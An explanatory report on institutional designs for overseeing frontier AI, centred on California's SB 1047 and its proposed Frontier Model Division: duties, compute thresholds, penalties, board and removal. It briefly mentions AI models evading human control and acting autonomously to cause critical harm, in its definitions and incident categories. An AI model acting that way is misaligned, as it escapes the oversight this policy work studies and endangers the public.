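# Who Oversees Frontier AI: New Regulators, Offices Inside Existing Departments, and Shared Duties

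## What it means to create a regulator or use an existing department

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several governments have passed or proposed safety laws for these models. These laws usually require developers to assess dangers, publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. They also have to name the public body that receives the reports, explains the duties and punishes developers who ignore them. Legislators can create a new regulator, add an office to an existing department, or share the tasks among existing departments. They can also let the industry run its own regulator under a government agency's supervision. Two laws with the same wording can have quite different effects depending on who does this work and who controls the people doing it.

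### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control. The definition needs the word "could" because a duty to test a model has to apply before anyone knows the results. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, more simply defined frontier systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company with a half-trained model could not tell from either definition whether the law applies to it, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that theirs was too imprecise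 for regulators to use.

They suggested using training compute as a first way to identify such models, and several legislatures have done so. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²⁶. California and New York both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Their laws also define a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue.

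The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate how much computation a model will use before training starts. Its weakness, as Anderljung and colleagues warned, is that better data and new algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation. A threshold fixed in a statute may therefore stop covering the models legislators had in mind, and somebody then needs the authority to change it.

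### The tasks a law has to assign

Anderljung and colleagues divided frontier regulation into setting standards, giving government a view of what developers are doing, and making sure developers comply. To write these aims into a statute, a legislature breaks them into more ordinary tasks, which it can give to one body or several.

- Guidance: someone has to write published advice on how a developer can meet duties that the statute states only in broad terms.
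- Incident reports: someone has to receive the notices that developers must send after a specified dangerous event, and decide whether they call for action.
- Certifications: where developers must sign a declaration that they have met their legal duties, someone has to collect the declarations and check them.
- Auditor oversight: if the law relies on third-party auditors, meaning private organisations independent of the developer, a public body may have to decide who is fit to audit.
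- Advisory committees: someone has to appoint and consult the outside experts or interested parties whose advice the body must hear but need not follow.
- Updating legal thresholds: someone has to revise the compute or revenue figures, or recommend that the legislature do it.
- Enforcement: someone has to investigate suspected breaches and seek fines or court orders.

Some of this work is filing, but the rest needs people who understand how a model can fail, and governments have few of them. Schuett and colleagues assumed this when they compared broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules, such as a set testing protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommended that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply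 them, and urgently build expertise. Under this approach, the body that writes the guidance has a great deal of influence because the statute leaves most of the detail open.

### How a statute gives an agency power

A government agency has authority over private companies only if the law grants it. *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, starts from the Supreme Court's description of U.S. agencies as "creatures of statute". A law creates the agency, lists its functions and sets limits on them, and courts can stop an agency that exceeds those limits. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and must fund it. Federal officials may not spend more than Congress has appropriated, so an agency with wide legal powers but no budget can do very little.

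Legislators also choose which official receives a power. Many statutes give it to the head of a department, who delegates it to a lower office and can later delegate it to a different one. If the statute instead names a particular officer, other officials cannot simply take over the job.

A statute may grant the power to make regulations, which are legally binding rules. Guidance is published advice on how to meet a legal duty and is not itself binding. To make a regulation, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Companies can then challenge it in court immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains that an agency can issue or withdraw guidance quickly because guidance does not require public comment or a waiting period.

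*Guidance Documents*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, sets out the basic legal distinction: rules that have gone through public comment have the force of law, and guidance does not. In practice the difference is less clear. A company that departs from guidance may have to explain itself to the same officials who decide whether to investigate it, and many will prefer to comply. In 2017 ACUS recommended that agencies not treat failure to follow a policy statement as sufficient grounds for action against anyone. Courts also look beyond whether a document is labelled as guidance. A federal appeals court declined to review Environmental Protection Agency guidance on mining permits because state authorities were free to ignore it. The same court did review the agency's guidance on air-pollution monitoring, despite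 a standard disclaimer that it was non-binding, because the guidance required state authorities to fix gaps in their permits.

In California, a state agency cannot enforce an "underground regulation", a rule that it should have put through the formal procedure but did not, according to California Globe's *Underground Regulations and California's Administrative Procedure Act*. A separate Office of Administrative Law reviews the regulations of more than 200 state agencies and departments, according to Capitol Weekly's *Statutory and regulatory laws on California underground regulations*. A California AI office with power to make regulations would normally need the Office of Administrative Law to approve them.

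Many agencies have only part of the power to punish. An agency that enforces its own law investigates a company, brings the case and seeks the penalty, either in a hearing inside the agency or in court with its own lawyers. Other agencies investigate and then refer the case to an attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, who decides whether to sue. Referral is the normal arrangement for federal lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014), the Justice Department conducts these lawsuits unless a statute provides otherwise, which lets the President influence, through the Attorney General, which cases go ahead. In California and New York, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a referral there passes the decision to an official the governor did not appoint.

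### Four arrangements

A separate regulator is a public body that a law creates outside any existing department, with its own head, budget and powers. One example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices in the United States. People often call such bodies independent agencies, but the phrase can mean only that the agency has no department secretary above it, which is one of the senses in Ballotpedia's *Independent agency*. An agency that is independent in this sense may or may not be able to resist a president or governor, or capture by the industry it regulates.

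An in-house office is a new division or office inside an existing department that answers to the department's head. California legislators proposed one for AI in 2024, the Frontier Model Division. The security of such an office depends partly on who created it. US department heads can set up offices on their own authority and rearrange them later. The Secretary of Homeland Security, for example, moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one part of the department to another in 2003 and back again in 2005. In March 2025, the US health department announced that it would combine five of its divisions and offices into a single new one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reorganization of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025). An office that the legislature has written into law is harder to remove. When the Nixon administration tried to shut down the Office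 of Economic Opportunity in 1973, a federal court stopped it because Congress had created the office and had not abolished it.

A law can divide oversight duties among existing departments without creating a new body. For example, an emergency-management office might receive incident reports while the attorney general brings lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service has noted that agencies with a shared mission sometimes work as equals and sometimes under a lead agency with authority to direct the others. Without a lead agency, the law may leave no single official responsible for oversight as a whole.

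A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs and pays for to make and enforce rules for its members, under a government agency's supervision. That supervision distinguishes it from voluntary promises. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which works under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anderljung and colleagues thought industry self-regulation was a useful first step for frontier AI but unlikely to be enough without government intervention.

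None of these labels indicates how much power a body has. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is part of the US health department, but it decides which medicines companies may sell. An office can hold serious power even if no statute mentions it. The Secretary of Labor created an Administrative Review Board and let it make the department's final decisions in whistleblower appeals, and a federal appeals court upheld the arrangement. ACUS, by contrast, is an independent federal agency that produces recommendations.

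The FDA also shows that a regulator can have power over companies without being secure against its own superiors. The Senate must confirm its commissioner, who reports to the health secretary. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, after 13 months. An unnamed federal health official quoted in KIOS's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026) attributed his departure to flavoured e-cigarettes, which the White House had pressed him to authorise. President Trump had already approved a plan to fire him, according to HealthDay's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Trump Pressure* (2026). An acting commissioner took over, followed in December by another, Sara Brenner, who had been advising the health secretary, as reported in Scripps News' *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

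### Five questions to ask of any regulator

Since the labels reveal so little, it is more useful to ask the same few things about every body:

1. Who appoints the head, and who can remove that person?
2. Who pays?
3. Can the body make binding rules?
4. Can it punish?
5. Who can overrule it?

Scholars of American government sort agencies in roughly this way. The ACUS *Sourcebook of United States Executive Agencies* records each agency's structure and the limits on removing its leaders, among other traits. The 2014 *Administrative Law Primer* listed six features that indicate an agency's independence, including protection from removal, a budget request that goes directly to Congress, and the right to litigate without the Justice Department.

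The FTC is a useful example because one of the answers about it changed in 2026. The President appoints its five commissioners to seven-year terms with the Senate's consent. Congress funds it through yearly appropriations, partly offset by fees from merging companies. It can make rules with the force of law. It also hears cases in-house, sues in federal court and has collected billions of dollars in civil penalties, as the majority recounted in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Courts can strike down what the commission does, and Congress can rewrite the 80 or so statutes it administers. The White House can also review its draft rules. The 2014 primer listed exemption from that review among the marks of an independent agency, but President Trump ended the exemption by executive order in February 2025.

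The law on when a President can remove FTC commissioners changed in 2026. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, on the different ground that their service did not fit the administration's priorities. That left two commissioners, both Republicans, on a body designed for five (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor*, 2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the firings were lawful. The majority reasoned that making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies are all executive power, and that whoever uses executive power must answer to the President. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it designed dozens of agencies.

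Congress could still create a separate federal regulator for AI, but it probably could no longer protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal if they had real power over companies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept its protection in a companion case because of its distinct history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other ways Congress can limit a president's control, such as requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote before the agency acts. Each can also slow the agency or leave it unable to act. The Court did not decide whether a president may directly dismiss a lower official appointed by a department head. Many heads of in-house offices are appointed this way.

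The ruling interprets the federal Constitution's article on the presidency, so it does not settle who may dismiss the head of a state agency. In California and New York that depends on state law.

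## What California's proposed Frontier Model Division would have done

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill set safety duties for developers of the largest AI models and created an office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them. Legislators amended it ten times, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The final version, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), no longer included the Division and had developers send their yearly statements of compliance to the Attorney General.

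The 3 July 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes the Division's duties most fully. The Division would have collected safety documents from a few developers, published summaries of them, written guidance, and set the amount of compute that brought a model under the law. It would have had no power to approve models or punish anyone. In April, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's newsletter, had warned of a new regulator with an "ambiguous and ambitious purview". That description fitted the spring versions of the bill better than the July one, which no longer required developers to obey the Division's guidance.

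### Covered models, critical harms and safety incidents

The bill would have imposed duties on developers of "covered models". These were models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computation. The developer would have estimated that cost using average cloud prices at the start of training.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning with fewer operations would have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would still have had to guard against any harm it might do.

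As introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) also covered models that could be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's 5 June version dropped that test and added the $100 million training-cost threshold. Developers could then have more easily told whether the law applied to them, but a cheaply trained model would not have been covered, however capable it was.

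A "critical harm" was any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model gave precise instructions for the attack;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where a person who did the same would commit a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
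- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that people could already get from other sources, so a model that repeated a published chemistry textbook would not have "enabled" a weapon. It also excluded harm from software containing a model if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It did not cover smaller harms, such as ordinary fraud or bias in a hiring tool.

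Developers would have had to report a "safety incident" even if nobody had been harmed. The July text defined it as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. The model might act on its own, without a user's request. Someone might steal, leak, misuse or gain unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The controls around the model might fail critically. Or someone might use the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

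The word "demonstrably" was a late addition to the bill. The February text covered a model "engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", and CalChamber objected that the bill did not explain what "unsafe" meant. It also argued that a developer who had released a model openly could not monitor everyone who used it. The July text partly met both complaints by tying every incident to critical harm and limiting reports to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer that found an intruder in its systems would still have faced a hard judgement, within days, about whether the break-in had demonstrably raised the risk of a mass-casualty event. A developer that did not want to report the break-in could have decided that it had not raised the risk.

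### What developers had to send

The first document was the safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing a model's risks. It had to specify which tests and results would give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to state when the developer would shut the model down and describe the testing in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. The developer had to give the Division a copy before training began, and an updated copy within 10 business days of any change.

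Certifications came next. Within 30 days of first releasing a model, the developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it had met the bill's safety requirements. It then had to certify again every year for as long as the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification, which had to contain:

- the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable;
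- an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them;
- an account of how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed and any outside parties the officer relied on;
- from 2028, the latest report by an independent auditor.

Perjury is a crime that requires a knowing falsehood, so an officer whose honest forecast turned out wrong would not have committed it. Trade associations opposing the bill nonetheless complained of potential criminal liability. The February text had applied perjury to a different document, in which a developer declared before training that its model was safe enough to be exempt from most of the duties. The June amendments abolished that exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024),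 an analysis written for a hearing on 18 June, pointed out that developers seeking the exemption had to assess a model that did not yet exist.

The Division would have had to review the certifications every year and publish "summarized findings". The bill did not require it to verify them or specify what should happen if it found one unconvincing. The July text also did not require developers to publish their protocols, so most people would have learned about them only through the Division's summaries. That text contained no exemption from California's Public Records Act, so journalists or competitors might have tried to get the full documents through records requests. The final version of the bill exempted protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General from such requests.

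The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they learned of it or knew enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The Division would then have had to publish the reports in anonymised form, which would have let other developers check their own systems for the same weakness. The bill set no deadline for publication and did not require the Division to investigate. Anonymity would also have offered little protection, because with only four or five developers filing, readers could have tried to guess which one had reported stolen weights.

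The Division could also have requested records from companies that rent out computing power. The bill applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Operators would have had to keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the Division or the Attorney General on request. The Division could have used these records to look for developers who were training a large model and had filed nothing.

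### Guidance that developers had to "consider"

The Division would have had to issue guidance, standards and best practices for preventing unreasonable risks, and to review them every 24 months. Its guidance could have included "more specific components of or requirements under" the developers' statutory duties, which were broad. For example, the bill required developers to put "reasonable safeguards" in place but did not list any.

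The guidance was more binding in some versions of the bill than in others. Under the 5 June text, a developer without an exemption would have had to "implement all covered guidance", which included relevant guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, as well as industry best practices. The developer's protocol would also have had to meet any further criteria in the Division's guidance. The Division could therefore have created new obligations by publishing guidance, which might have violated California's ban on underground regulations.

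The June amendments removed both provisions and required developers only to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, the federal agency and other reputable standard-setting organisations. A developer could have read the Division's advice on testing for biological risks, decided its own method was better, and used that instead. Ignoring the advice would still have been a breach, though perhaps one that was hard to prove.

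The guidance would probably still have mattered in court. If the Attorney General had sued, a judge or jury would have had to decide whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, and official advice that the developer had read and rejected would have been an obvious piece of evidence.

The Division's role in audits also shrank. Under the 5 June text, it would have run an optional scheme for accrediting outside auditors. The Assembly privacy committee then proposed a much stronger rule. From 2028, no developer could use or release a covered model without a certificate of compliance from a private auditor accredited by the Division. An auditor could therefore have kept a model off the market by withholding the certificate.

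The July text dropped both the certificate and the accreditation. It required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and send the report to the Division, whose only remaining task in this area was to publish guidance on how to audit well. A critical report would have given the Attorney General useful evidence, but the model could have stayed on sale. In the spring, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had asked for the Division either to audit developers itself or to certify their auditors, but the July text gave it neither power. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had quoted the request and suggested that such audits might be critical to proper oversight.

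### Updating the compute threshold

The Division would have had one substantial power to make binding rules. It would have had to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The regulations would have set two compute thresholds, one for training a new model and one for fine-tuning an existing one. If the Division missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

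The Assembly privacy committee, which proposed this power, thought the threshold might need to be raised or lowered. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A 10²⁵ model might one day be dangerous, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at that level. But 10²⁶ models might also prove harmless, and a fixed threshold would then leave the Division handling large amounts of paperwork about them.

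The committee was more worried about fine-tuning. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's documentation, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is roughly one 65-millionth of that amount. Under the bill's starting figures, someone else could fine-tune a model with almost a third of the minimum compute for a covered model while the original developer remained responsible for its safety. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after that much fine-tuning.

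The bill would have required the Division to set thresholds to identify the models that posed the greatest risk. The thresholds would have had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The Division would also have had to consider similar federal thresholds and the views of academics, industry, government and open-source developers.

The division could not have changed the $100 million cost figure, except to publish a yearly adjustment for inflation. The committee's analysis presented this limit as a reassurance to small companies, but acknowledged that the Legislature might have to act if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

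Such models did become cheaper. After Ethan Mollick, a business professor, wrote about Anthropic's new model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the company told him that the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Simon Willison (2025). In December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had also used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

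The bill's starting definition would not have covered these models. The Division could have covered more of them by lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵, but only those that cost over $100 million. It could not have brought a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the law.

Kaplan's evidence is relevant to the bill, though he was arguing against a different limit, one based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on that measure but scored lower on Anthropic's index of overall capability, 137 to 149, because o3 had gained so much from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. Kaplan wanted regulators to rely partly on tests of the finished model. The Division could not have switched to such tests, because the bill defined covered models by compute and cost.

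### Advice for the Attorney General and juries

Under the July version of the bill, the Division would have had to advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Even if it found a serious breach, it could only have referred the matter to the Attorney General, who could have disregarded its advice or sued without it. The February text said the Attorney General "shall commence a civil action" on reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law, but by 5 June "shall" had become "may".

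The Attorney General would also have had sources of information that the Division lacked. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangerous models or broken rules to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. Those officials could choose to share a complaint with the Division if they thought it served the public interest. The Division's staff might therefore have reviewed a company's certification without knowing that one of the company's engineers had reported it as false.

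The Division would also have had to draft model jury instructions, which are standard explanations of the law that a judge can read to jurors. The draft had to cover everything the bill required of a developer, how the Division's own regulations should fit in, and how jurors could tell whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of similar companies. The Division would have been well placed to write that last part because it would have held all the protocols. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, would have decided whether to adopt the draft.

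In February, these instructions were meant for lawsuits by people a model had injured. By July, they were meant for cases about violations of the bill's safety duties, which the bill allowed only the Attorney General to bring.

### The two advisory committees

The Division would have had to appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when an AI-related danger might justify proclaiming a state of emergency, and how to respond. Such a proclamation temporarily gives the Governor extra powers. The Division would also have had to publish guidance on the kinds of AI incident likely to qualify and the orders the Governor could give in response. Under the bill, this guidance would not have restricted the Governor's authority.

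The Governor would thus have had a prepared list of options and a group of people to call, which would have been some help in a fast-moving crisis. The bill did not specify the committee's size, its members' required expertise or how quickly they had to meet. It also gave members no right to see incident reports before publication, although the Division could presumably have shared them with the committee.

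The second committee dealt with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may freely download, modify and pass on. It had three jobs:

- to issue guidelines for evaluating open-source models that could not cause critical harm;
- to advise the Legislature on incentives, such as tax credits, for developers of open-source models outside the bill's scope;
- to advise the Division on future policies and laws affecting open-source development.

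Most of the committee's work would have concerned models that the bill did not regulate. The committee would have given open-source developers, who were among the bill's most worried critics, a formal way to reach the Division. It could have influenced the duties of someone who wanted to release a covered model openly only through its advice.

Under the February text, the Division would also have run confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaking competition law, given the Legislature technical advice on AI bills, and monitored both safety risks and the market for AI models. All three duties were gone from the bill by 5 June.

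### Fees and the programs fund

The Division would have had to charge fees, including one for submitting a certification, to cover, but not exceed, the reasonable costs of its work. The money would have gone into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund. The Division could have spent it only after the Legislature appropriated it, so legislators could have held back money that developers had already paid.

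The bill specified neither a fee amount nor a budget for the Division. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that a different proposal, a state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies, would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The Division had a narrower job and might have cost much less. If it had needed $5 million a year and five developers had filed, each would have owed about $1 million, or 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

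Funding the Division would have been harder in its first year or two. According to the bill's supporters and the Assembly privacy committee, no existing model met the definition in June 2024, so at that point there was nobody to charge for a certification. The bill appropriated no money, so unless the Legislature advanced some from elsewhere, the Division could not have hired the experts it needed to write its first guidance. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already urged a focus on building up the Division's resources.

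### One developer's year

Suppose the July text had become law and the Division had left the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In January 2028, a company starts training a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which cost $200 million at cloud prices. The company's year might look like this.

| Date in 2028 | What the company does | What the Division does |
|---|---|---|
| January | Writes its safety protocol and sends a copy before training starts | Receives the protocol; has no power to approve or reject it |
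| 6 March | Changes one of its tests | Receives the new protocol by 20 March |
| May | Assesses whether the model could cause critical harm and adds safeguards | Nothing |
| 1 June | Releases the model | Nothing |
| By 1 July | Certifies compliance under penalty of perjury and pays the fee | Receives the certification |
| 12 September, 9 a.m. | Discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights | Should receive a report by 9 a.m. on 15 September, and later publishes it without the company's name |
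| 1 December, a date the Division has chosen | Files its annual certification with the auditor's report | Reviews it and publishes a summary |

The company could release its model on 1 June without anyone's permission and submit its first certification up to a month later. The Assembly privacy committee likewise insisted in its analysis that the bill did not create a licensing regime. The bill did forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the company had to judge that risk itself, and a court might later decide that it had judged wrongly.

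Now suppose that the company's lawyers argue for a week over whether the theft counts as an incident, and the report arrives on 22 September. The Division can tell the Attorney General that the company appears to have broken the 72-hour rule. If the Attorney General sues and wins, the court can impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model:

0.10 × $200 million = $20 million.

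The following year the company changes its protocol again and forgets to send the Division a copy. The maximum for a later violation is 30%:

0.30 × $200 million = $60 million.

These percentages were maximums, and a court could well have chosen a much smaller sum for a late form. They applied only to the cost of compute at average cloud prices, not to researchers' salaries. The maximum did not depend on the company's revenue or the damage done, so a company that had spent just over $100 million on compute would have faced a penalty of at most about $10 million for a first violation, even if its model had contributed to a catastrophe. However, the Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and legal costs.

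A court could have ordered the company to modify, shut down or delete the model only if the model had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A late report would not have met that test, but the stolen weights might have if the Attorney General could show what the thieves were about to do with them. Even then, shutting down the company's copy would not have disabled the thieves' copy.

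### Who would have controlled the Division

The July text put the Division under the "direct supervision" of a five-member Board of Frontier Models and named no head for the Division itself. It let the Governor appoint an executive officer to run the board, subject to Senate confirmation, and dismiss the officer at any time and for any reason.

From 2026 the Governor would also have filled three of the board's seats, again with Senate confirmation: one for the open-source community, one for the AI industry and one for academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have filled one seat. The bill set no terms of office for board members and no grounds for removing them, and it did not bar employees of the companies that filed with the Division from serving. A governor who disliked the Division's work would have had considerable influence over it through the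 executive officer and a majority of the board. The 5 June version of the bill had no board and placed the Division inside the state's Department of Technology.

Developers would have paid for the Division through fees, and the Legislature would have decided each year how much of that money the Division could spend.

The Division could have issued binding rules on the two compute thresholds and on the format and date of the annual certification, but only guidance on other matters. Its power over the certification would have given it some control over how much detail companies provided.

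The division could not impose penalties; only a court could. Under the bill, only the Attorney General could ask a court to penalize a breach of the safety duties. The Labor Commissioner could sue over the treatment of whistleblowers.

Several bodies could have overruled the Division. The board would have supervised all of its work, and its threshold regulations would normally have needed approval from the Office of Administrative Law and could then have been challenged in court. The Legislature could have rewritten its duties or withheld its money. The board and the Division would both have been part of the state's Government Operations Agency. The bill declared the board independent of the Department of Technology, but it did not specify whether the agency's secretary could give the board orders.

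## Why the Frontier Model Division was moved and then removed

The Division started the year inside the Department of Technology. In June, an Assembly committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency because the committee was giving it more power. Wiener removed it from the bill in August, before either house took its final vote. According to his sponsors, he did so because some of the people they had consulted thought it meant too much bureaucracy. The July version of the Division had lasted about six weeks. Part of its work went to two existing offices, and the rest was not reassigned.

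### A new team in the Department of Technology

Until June, the bill placed the Division in the California Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state's own computer projects. The department usually worked with other state offices, so overseeing companies like OpenAI would have been new to it. The Division would have been an ordinary office within the department, with no board above it.

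In May the department said it expected the work to cost more than $7 million at the start and more than $9 million a year after that, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). It wanted 26 posts, two of them temporary, plus outside consultants to supply expertise while it recruited. An annual cost of $9 million works out to about $375,000 for each of the 24 permanent posts, including spending on consultants.

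The same bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and the department's estimate did not separate its cost from the Division's. The figures also date from before June, when the Assembly gave the Division harder work. The department expected the money to come from the General Fund, the state's main account, even though the bill required the Division to recover its own costs through fees.

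The committee had put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs. It released the bill on 16 May with amendments from Wiener that deleted several of the Division's duties. These were probably the confidential meetings for developers, the market monitoring and the technical advice to the Legislature, which were all gone from the bill by 5 June. Committee staff also remarked that many of that session's AI bills would require duplicative work and could produce inconsistent recommendations. They were criticising the whole group of bills, but the criticism clearly applied to an office that only one of them would create.

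The full Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, with the Division still in it.

### More power and a board to supervise it

The next big change came from the California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee, which heard the bill on 18 June. It wanted the Division to reset the compute thresholds every year, and it wanted developers to get a certificate from a Division-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The committee recognised that together these powers would let the Division decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them. Without going to court, the Division could have brought in more developers by lowering the threshold, and made the certificate harder to get by toughening accreditation standards.

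The committee therefore created the five-member Board of Frontier Models to "supervise and direct" the Division, citing transparency, accountability and public participation. It hoped that reserving seats for industry, academia and the open-source community would keep the Division's work fair.

The committee also moved the Division, but not CalCompute, from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency. The department is part of that agency, so the Division rose only one level, but it no longer answered to the department's director. The committee gave no separate reason for this move, but a board chosen by the Governor and both houses would have fitted awkwardly under a department director.

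The committee approved the bill 8–0, though it knew the design was unfinished. Wiener promised to keep working on the board's structure and responsibilities. By 3 July, after a hearing in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, the bill no longer included the compulsory certificate or the accreditation scheme, and the Division was left to publish guidance on how to audit. The bill kept the five-seat board to supervise the weakened Division, although one of the two powers that had justified the board had lasted about two weeks.

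### Who objected

The California Chamber of Commerce criticised the Division's purview in April, but most of the objections that the Assembly committees quoted that summer were about other parts of the bill. Two of the quoted passages did not mention the Division. In one, the Chamber's coalition of trade associations told the privacy committee in June that the bill was inconsistent with federal regulation, set vague requirements and made developers liable for what other people did with their models. In the other, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill favoured the largest existing developers over newcomers.

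The opposition grew quickly after that. The privacy committee's analysis listed about 20 opponents, and the Judiciary Committee's analysis for 2 July listed well over 100, including many start-ups and two prominent start-up investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Google opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, and Meta registered "concerns". In a joint letter, the Chamber and other business groups again called the bill's standards vague and impractical.

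Complaints about vague duties had some bearing on the Division. When a statute specifies less, developers depend more on the office that writes the guidance, so a company that feared unclear rules had reason to fear that office too. But this is an inference about the opponents' motives, and it would apply to any body that wrote the guidance.

The clearest evidence that somebody wanted the Division removed comes from Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three outside groups that promoted the bill as its sponsors. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the Division was removed because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". He did not name the stakeholders, but he mentioned conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, so the worry may have come from any of these groups.

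The sponsors conceded the point instead of defending the Division. Wiener's side argued that little would be lost, because the Attorney General had always enforced the bill. That was true of lawsuits, but the Division would also have done work before anyone sued, such as reading the certifications every year and warning other developers about incidents.

### What replaced the Division

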